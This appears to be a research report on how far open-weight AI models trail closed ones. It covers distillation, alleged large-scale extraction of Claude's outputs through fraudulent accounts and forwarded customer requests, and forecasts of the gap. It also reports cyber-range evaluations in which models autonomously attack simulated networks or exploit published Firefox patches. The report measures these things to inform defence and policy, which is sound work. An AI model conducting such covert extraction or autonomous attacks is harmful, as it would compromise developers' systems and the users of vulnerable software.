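| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
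| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest student beat that by only 9 points, compared with 46 for R1 and 37 for the largest student. On MATH, the same small model kept most of R1's score. A small model evidently has enough capacity for the routines of school mathematics but not for R1's knowledge of science.

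DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the student model trained on R1's outputs. This is strong evidence that a weaker developer gains from a good teacher. In this case, though, DeepSeek had published R1's reasoning in full.

Epoch AI used the R1 results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. This range suggests that single tests are a poor guide, so Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one step in its training, so it saved at most sixfold. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's small models seem to have several times fewer parameters than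 the models they were distilled from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates from this evidence that the saving is several-fold across a wide range of skills. The estimate combines savings in tokens and parameters, which do not translate neatly into compute. It is also hard to convert into months, because a company may use what it saves to train a larger model or run more experiments.

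### The accusations of 2026

Distillation is legal in general, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly targeting coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

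In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher numbers and named more companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no number given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
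| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' output, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days. If the allegation is true, scores measured through those companies' services could partly reflect Claude's ability, though Anthropic does not report that the forwarded requests included any tests. Tests on downloaded weights, like CAISI's runs on its own servers, avoid this problem.

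The most prominent accusation concerns Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied that there was no time to train a new model between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's launch on 15 July. It also reports that outside experts saw no evidence for the charge.

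Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5. They do not rule out some late fine-tuning on Fable 5, since fine-tuning takes far less time than pretraining and the model was already on the DeepSWE leaderboard of 20 June. The dates also have no bearing on whether Moonshot trained on older Claude models. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, and Zhipu was the company that tried to distil Fable. The claim that Moonshot trained on Claude therefore has more support than the claim that it trained on Fable 5.

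China's Ministry of Commerce also responded on 27 July, calling the accusations baseless and a double standard and claiming that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have launched products based on Chinese open models, whose developers publish the weights for such use. Closed developers' own data has also been in dispute. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers who accused it of downloading pirated books for training (Fortune, 2026).

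On 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory lists the models that each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The governments still disagreed in November. AsiaOne reports that American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July, but the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete promises.

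Anthropic has the best view of traffic to its own models, but it also competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. It has published counts and methods without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies.

### Is distillation central or overrated?

The American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amounts of data are large enough to matter. Interconnects estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The models distilled from R1 needed only about 4 billion.

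K3's weak points are another piece of evidence. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76%, although K3 was close to them in ordinary coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, and that Claude's safety systems had blocked answers about attacks. The scores fit that explanation, but Moonshot may simply have put little effort into this skill, and open models have also trailed on PortBench, which involves no attacks.

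Lambert accepts that Chinese laboratories train on Claude's outputs but thinks the effect is modest. He thinks this practice, called distillation, mainly helps at the fine-tuning stage, where a model picks up its manner and a basic approach to each kind of task. The strongest skills come from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert says a company with a few good samples from a closed model may gain a few months in one domain, but must then do the expensive reinforcement learning itself.

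Training on a stronger model's outputs does not always produce a better model. Lambert points out that a leading open collection of reasoning examples still uses outputs from QwQ-32B, an old open model. Many researchers have tried stronger models without improving the results, and nobody knows why. Experienced American open developers have also not caught up with K3, which any company could do if training on its outputs were enough.

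The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong closed model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that a large run has tens of millions of attempts, so using the best closed models to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Anthropic's September figures weaken the argument about volume, because Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, Alibaba could have had 20 to 40 million attempts graded in one to two weeks, if each attempt needed only one exchange.

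A company can also use a closed model before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic reports that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used it to help build training environments. The company pays for each task once and can reuse it for thousands of attempts. Closed models can therefore supply difficult problems with reliable checks, which Lambert considers the hardest thing to produce.

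The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's evidence is about how much data companies took, while Lambert's argument is about how much that data improves a model. Settling the second question would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, and no accused company has published such a test. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures. On the available evidence, distillation probably gives open developers a faster start on each new skill, but Moonshot could not have built K3 from copied answers alone.

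Closed developers' countermeasures may be a better test. In an April memo, Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic has since tightened its account checks and made Claude's full reasoning harder to obtain. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came close to the frontier in October, mostly through more reinforcement learning. But Moonshot could have trained it on exchanges collected earlier, so one release is not enough to tell whether Kratsios is right.

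### Did open models stay close in code?

In February 2026 Lambert predicted that coding would be the one domain where open models stayed close behind closed ones, because GitHub has public code to train on and a computer can check the answers. Ten months later, the prediction looks right for familiar kinds of coding, where the lag is around three months, but weaker for unfamiliar work.

Checkable answers seem the more important of his two reasons. The web also has billions of pictures and a vast amount of recorded speech, yet open models are nine or ten months behind in both domains. Pictures and speech lack an automatic check, so improvement depends more on human judgement and on private records of what customers choose. CAISI's results in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, also support this explanation, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with closed models.

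Open models are far behind in cybersecurity even though a program can check whether an attack worked, so automatic checks alone don't close the gap. Developers also need suitable problems to train their models on, and public code contains many ordinary faults but few worked examples of sophisticated attacks. The least familiar coding tasks may have the same problem. For example, a billing system with undocumented tax rules is easy to test once someone has written the tests, but few such systems are public.

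## Can the size of the gap be forecast?

It is reasonable to guess that open language models will be three to nine months behind closed ones next year, because most measurements have found a gap of that size. Forecasts of when the gap will close have been much less accurate. Tests of the same models show conflicting trends, and any long forecast also depends on how fast the best models improve and which companies keep publishing their weights.

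### Does catch-up time halve in each era?

The most optimistic forecast for open models comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide progress since 2022 into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models using tools to carry out long tasks). For each era they chose benchmarks that mattered at the time and ran most of the tests themselves. They rescaled the scores so that the era's best result was 100, then averaged them with equal weights. The first era's benchmarks covered school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions, while the third era's covered software engineering, web research and customer service in banking.

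The catch-up time is how long an open model took to reach the score of the era's first leading closed model. The early-scaling figure below is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI started selling GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Average time between frontier releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
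| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

The time an open model takes to match the first leader of an era has roughly halved with each era. If it halved again, matching the first leader of the next era would take two and a half to three months.

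Three eras are very few points for a trend. A halving curve has two adjustable numbers, its starting height and its rate, so only one point remains to test it. The result also depends heavily on the choice of starting model. GPT-4o belongs to the first era too, and DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of it after about seven months, which SemiAnalysis counts as a match. If GPT-4o is the starting model, catching up took slightly longer in the reasoning era than before it.

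The dates when open models caught up are just as debatable. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 10 points, so an open model outside the comparison had probably matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. On Epoch AI's index, an open model matched the stronger GPT-4 two months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. In the reasoning era, the original R1 fell 12.1 points short of o1-preview on the SemiAnalysis composite but matched it on several individual benchmarks after 4.3 months. If that counts as catching up, open models didn't catch up any faster in the agentic era. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on the firm's own tests and starting with it gives a longer catch-up time.

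Catch-up times may instead have fallen because closed developers have been releasing models more often. The last column of the table suggests that open models have stayed two to four frontier releases behind throughout. If that is the reason, catch-up times would stop falling once the releases stopped speeding up.

### Opposite trends in the same models

Around June 2026, Dborin plotted how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date very seriously and repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across them was flat, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to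 one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other tests.

The result can also depend on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds that the lag on the Intelligence Index was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. It fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses a different measure, finds that the lag was smallest about a month later, around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

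The forecast can depend on which index is used to measure the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) fitted curves to the scores of Chinese and American models, a division that nearly matches open and closed at the frontier. The fitted curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI).

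Coding and agent tasks, the skills open models have improved most, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The ECI includes tests such as FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The Intelligence Index also stops at 100, which could make the gap between leaders and followers look smaller near the top. But after scaling01 corrected for this, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster bursts of progress than the American companies, so the narrowing in familiar coding tasks is probably real. For general ability, a steady lag has better support because it appears across many benchmarks.

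### How earlier forecasts did

In a memo leaked in May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", a Google researcher argued that open developers were quickly closing the gap in quality and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. GPT-4 then stayed ahead of every open model for about 14 months. The researcher was right about cheap customisation, including the LoRA method that users of open image models now rely on. The commercial argument looks weaker, because a lead of a few months can evidently be worth a lot. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since its coding product, Claude Code, went on general sale in May 2025.

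In October 2024, the annual State of AI report described OpenAI's lead as largely gone. Fortune (2024) listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that had caught up. That was fair on older tests, but OpenAI had reopened the gap a month earlier with o1-preview.

In November 2024, TIME reported that open models were about a year behind and that the outlook depended on whether Meta would release Llama 4 openly. The lag did shrink within two months, but because of DeepSeek's R1. Meta published Llama 4 the following spring, and the model was a disappointment.

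In February 2026 Lambert thought a lag of 6 to 9 months was by far the most likely outcome. Composite indexes have since shown shorter lags and private benchmarks slightly longer ones, so the range was sensible. The straight-line projection that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026 was wrong. On that date the best open model was 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis' newer Progress Index.

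Predictions that closed models would pull away have a mixed record too. In July, scaling01 argued that nobody would be talking about catch-up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both models came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index after 64 days, though it remained far behind on harder coding work.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that American closed laboratories will draw clearly ahead. It also predicts that Chinese open developers will have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later. It should be possible to check this forecast during 2027.

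### Turning a lag into a forecast

Published lags mostly look backward, so a forecast needs an assumption about how fast open models will improve. If G is the level gap in points and r is the number of points that open models gain in a year, they reach today's frontier after

t = G / r

years. The backward-looking lag uses the closed models' past rate instead, so it works as a forecast only if open models will improve as fast as closed ones did.

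In mid-July 2026, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI score at 155.5, against 160 for Claude Fable 5, and put the backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. If the best open models kept to that pace, they would close the 4.5-point gap 3.9 months later, in mid-November. The 90% interval for K3's score was 153.9 to 158.2, and that uncertainty alone gives a forecast range of 1.6 to 5.3 months.

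The estimate was reasonable, though open models may have caught up slightly faster than it predicted. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was already level with Fable 5's successor, as measured by the Progress Index rather than the ECI.

Faster progress at the frontier would not have changed the November date, because Fable 5's score was fixed, but it would change how far behind open models are afterwards. The table projects the same 4.5-point gap forward to July 2027. The two faster rates are those scaling01 found for Anthropic, without and with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations.

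| Frontier, points a year | Open models, points a year | Level gap in July 2027 | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 13.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 18.1 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 months | 7.7 months |
| 25 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 7.5 months | 13.7 months |
| 25 | 25 | 4.5 | 2.2 months | 2.2 months |

In the third case, an analyst in July 2027 would report that open models were seven and a half months behind, but those models would need nearly 14 months to reach the frontier as it stood that day. The backward-looking lag understates how far behind open models are whenever closed models are improving faster. The last row shows the opposite possibility, that whatever speeds up closed developers also speeds up open ones.

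### What can break a trend

All these projections assume smooth progress, but progress sometimes jumps. scaling01 counts one clear jump in about five years, with reasoning models in 2024, and a more doubtful one with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Image generation had two more, both from OpenAI. In each case, one company had a method or product that others needed months to copy. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. A trend line drawn just before a jump will make open models look closer to catching up than they are.

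The best public models are a poor guide to the best that exist, because companies keep some models to themselves. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, selected organisations got it on 7 April, and Fable 5, probably a smaller model distilled from it, came out later still. On scaling01's trend, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's score around 7 March 2027 (90% interval: late December to mid-June). That would be 11 months after the limited release and more than a year after Anthropic's staff first had the model.

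When a developer withholds a model, the measured lag shrinks because open models are catching up with a public frontier that has stopped moving. But the true lag may grow, because rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use, which Epoch AI names as one of the limits of distillation. Nobody knows how much this would matter. Interconnects expects changes in access to closed models' outputs to have little effect on the balance between open and closed models, since open developers have plenty of talent and enough computing power to keep pace on established benchmarks.

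AI could also speed up the research of the companies that own the best models. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered this effect noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to become much larger within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. The third row of the table roughly shows that case.

### Who decides to publish

The gap depends on which models companies choose to release openly, and Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how much one such decision can matter. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It scored 155.1 on the ECI, while the best open model that week, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scored 149.9. A closed model had first reached GLM-5.1's score eight months earlier and Muse Spark's score two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the lag would have dropped that day from about eight months to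 about two. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the true effect could have been much smaller.

Meta had been the leading Western advocate of open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By spring 2026 the company planned a mix of open and closed models. According to Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, Meta might remove features from the open versions for safety reasons, and could reserve advanced skills, such as writing code, for the closed ones.

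Meta partly reversed course on 15 October, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Meta still kept most of its lead over open rivals. The news site AiSeek (2026) notes that the model is weaker than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released earlier the same week.

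Alibaba has moved in different directions in different domains. Until the summer of 2026, it kept its largest language models closed and released smaller ones openly. In August, days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as the first of Alibaba's top-tier Max models with downloadable weights. The download handles only text and lacks the full million-token context (the amount the model can take in at once), so the best version is still the one on Alibaba's own service. In images and speech, Alibaba has released some good open models, but its highest-rated ones are closed.

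Competition probably explains much of this. Moonshot and Z.ai had been taking turns as the leading open developer of language models while Alibaba's best ones stayed closed. Alibaba faced no similar pressure from an open rival in speech. Chang reports that analysts linked the earlier closures to falling profits in Chinese online retail, Alibaba's main business.

A licence can keep weights public and still bring in money. The clearest attempt is Kimi K3's custom licence, which requires hosting businesses above a 20-million-dollar threshold to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. Smaller cloud companies had already signed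 similar agreements.

Other Chinese developers have found their own compromises, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). DeepSeek kept a permissive licence for V4 Pro but raised the peak-hour price of its own service by 350%. MiniMax banned commercial use of one model, then allowed commercial use of the next below a revenue threshold. These licences had brought in little money by August. If royalties grow, companies will have a reason to keep publishing their best models. Otherwise, the funding trouble that Interconnects predicts becomes more likely, and the lag could grow because a capable company stops publishing.

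Amazon has a different reason to publish. On 1 December 2026 it released the weights of Ergo, a language model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Amazon also rents out computers and designs its own chips, and *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that it optimised the model for those chips. It can therefore earn money when customers run a free model in its data centres. A company with that kind of business may keep publishing when a company that relies on selling access to its models cannot afford to.

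### Which indicators to watch

In code, the most informative indicator is how open models perform on new tests with unpublished problems. Amazon (2026) published a useful comparison with Ergo, including two sets of tasks from its own businesses that it keeps out of training.

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 | 69.2 |
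| AI SWE, unpublished | Ergo, 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, unpublished | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 | 7.3 |

Open models were 20 points behind on AI SWE and 52 points behind on the longest tasks, although a forecast based on DeepSWE would have put them level already. Amazon designed and ran the unpublished tests, and they may favor its own model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a similar pattern. It scored 58.6 on AI SWE, passing GPT-5.5 about six months after that model's release, which fits the longer estimates for unfamiliar coding. The date when an open model passes 70 on Ultra Long Horizon would be more useful for forecasting the next few years than another near-tie on a public test.

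In September 2026, the best open image model was 136 points behind GPT Image 2, which scored 1,171 on the Artificial Analysis arena. Open models had gained 161 points in the previous 19 months, and at that pace they would need another 16 months to catch up. At the pace of the last ten months, when they gained only 35 points, they would need more than three years. Both estimates are well above the backward-looking lag of ten months. A single strong release could make them obsolete, especially if a company with a leading language model built an image generator into it and published the weights.

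By the same calculation, open speech models would take 22 to 30 months from August 2026 to match that month's leader. The lower figure uses their rate of improvement from Kokoro to Fish Audio S2 Pro, and the higher one also counts the next five months, when no better open model appeared. Drama 3's first arena score could change this estimate immediately. For judging the risk of deception, a new listening test in which people try to tell current open models from real speakers would be more useful than any arena score.

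Release terms are worth following in all three domains. Signs of a coming change include a longer wait between a model's launch and the release of its weights, a downloadable version with fewer abilities than the paid service, and a flagship released without weights after open predecessors. Voxtral 3 is a recent example in speech. Each of these signs can widen the gap for users even if the developers' skills have not changed.

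## Which policies count on open models lagging behind?

Several American and European policies count on open models lagging behind closed ones, though few state how long the lag has to be. Some treat closed models as an early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. Others use training compute to decide which models to regulate, assume that a weaker open model adds little danger, or try to keep Chinese developers behind by restricting their chip supply. The early-warning idea has held up best. In cybersecurity, where the warning matters most, open models in 2026 were about four to seven months behind, which is enough time to prepare some defences but far too little for others.

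### Closed models as an early warning

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds and be ready to act. This included monitoring how long open models take to gain a capability that leading closed models already have. Officials who see a closed model help with a dangerous task can start preparing before an open model can do the same.

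The report was only advice, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it. CAISI, the government's testing centre, now does some of the monitoring that NTIA proposed.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, relies on the same idea. According to the plan, the United States leads in AI, so the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan therefore asks CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks. It also encourages open releases, partly so that American models become the standard abroad, and leaves the choice between open and closed to the developer. It is a policy statement and puts no legal duties on developers.

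In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". This is a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still strengthen society's defences. Toner was responding to a proposal to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

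The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever system is most advanced at the time. Training such systems costs more each year, so a government can find them by watching the largest clusters of chips. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. A government trying to contain the ability would have to watch more people over time and would have less success.

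Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year or less. An attacker who can rent servers does not have to wait for smaller models to catch up. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, but anyone with enough money could run it on rented machines from the day its weights came out.

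To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers keep new capabilities private for longer and that researchers get better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming. Preparations need not involve AI. They could include training the operators of critical infrastructure or planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind, as a complement to changing what models can do. Toner does not promise that preparation would be enough, since the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not the risk of losing control of AI systems.

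### What four or eight months buys

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how long a defence takes to reach everyone who needs it. Suppose a closed model shows that it can break into a certain kind of software, and a fix then spreads at a steady rate until every system has it after D months. An open model with the same ability comes out after L months. On that day, the share of systems without the fix is 1 − L/D. Averaged over all systems, the time exposed to the open model is

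E = (D − L)² / 2D

months, provided that D is greater than L. The difference is squared because a shorter lead leaves more systems unprotected and also leaves them unprotected for longer.

| Time for the fix to reach every system | Unprotected at open release, 4-month lead | Unprotected at open release, 8-month lead | Average exposure, 4-month lead | Average exposure, 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
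| 2 months | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 33% | 0% | 0.3 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 67% | 33% | 2.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 24 months | 83% | 67% | 8.3 months | 5.3 months |

The rollout times are invented. Two months might describe an app that updates itself, and 24 months a factory that has to replace machines. The difference between the two leads does not matter for the app. For a fix that takes a year, cutting the lead from eight months to four doubles the share of unprotected systems and quadruples the average exposure. Even eight months is far too short for the factory.

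Real defences also take time to begin. If the software's maker and its customers need three months to agree on a fix, a four-month lead leaves one month for the rollout. In the 12-month case, 92% of systems are then still unprotected when the open model appears. But defenders gain time if they can use a closed model before the public can.

### How far behind are open models in cybersecurity?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

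The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from beginner to expert level and test one skill at a time. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

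AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step. Still, the longer lag on long tasks matches coding, where open models fall further behind as the work gets longer and less familiar.

In an assessment on NIST's website, CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

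The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before its weights came out. NIST published the results on 23 July and updated them in August. On average, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once given initial access.

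K3 did worse at ExploitBench, the test of exploiting software flaws. It scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the leading American models' average of 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious result, which gives an attacker control of the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. This gap was much larger than K3's gap on ordinary coding tests that month, partly because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April.

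The institutes called the assessment preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed points out that the completed attempt does not show how reliably K3 could attack real corporate networks.

Two later open models reduced the gap. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on a version of Epoch AI's index built for cyber skills. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security, although neither could finish the hardest one.

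| Source | Open model | Comparable closed model or level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

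AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. The lag fell between 2025 and 2026, but these figures do not show that it is still falling. The models that anyone can download have still become more capable. In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large advances of April. By December, one open model had reached the level of closed models in June.

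### What happened to the head start on Mythos?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, describe this as a head start for defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers judge that GLM-5.3 also has a strong ability to build complete attacks by itself.

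Z.ai announced that model on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that schedule, the head start lasted 143 days, or 4.7 months. This is shorter than the lag Lee and Barry found, because Anthropic's researchers asked whether a model had a certain kind of ability, not whether it matched Mythos Preview's scores.

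In the example above, a fix that takes a year to spread would have reached 39% of systems in 4.7 months. Even after 10,000 flaws are found, someone has to repair each one and users have to install the repair. In June, when about half of the head start had passed, intelligence leaders from the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

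For some flaws, defenders have much less time than the lag between open and closed models. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Now that an open model can do this, the useful defence is to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, because a longer lead over the next open model would not help.

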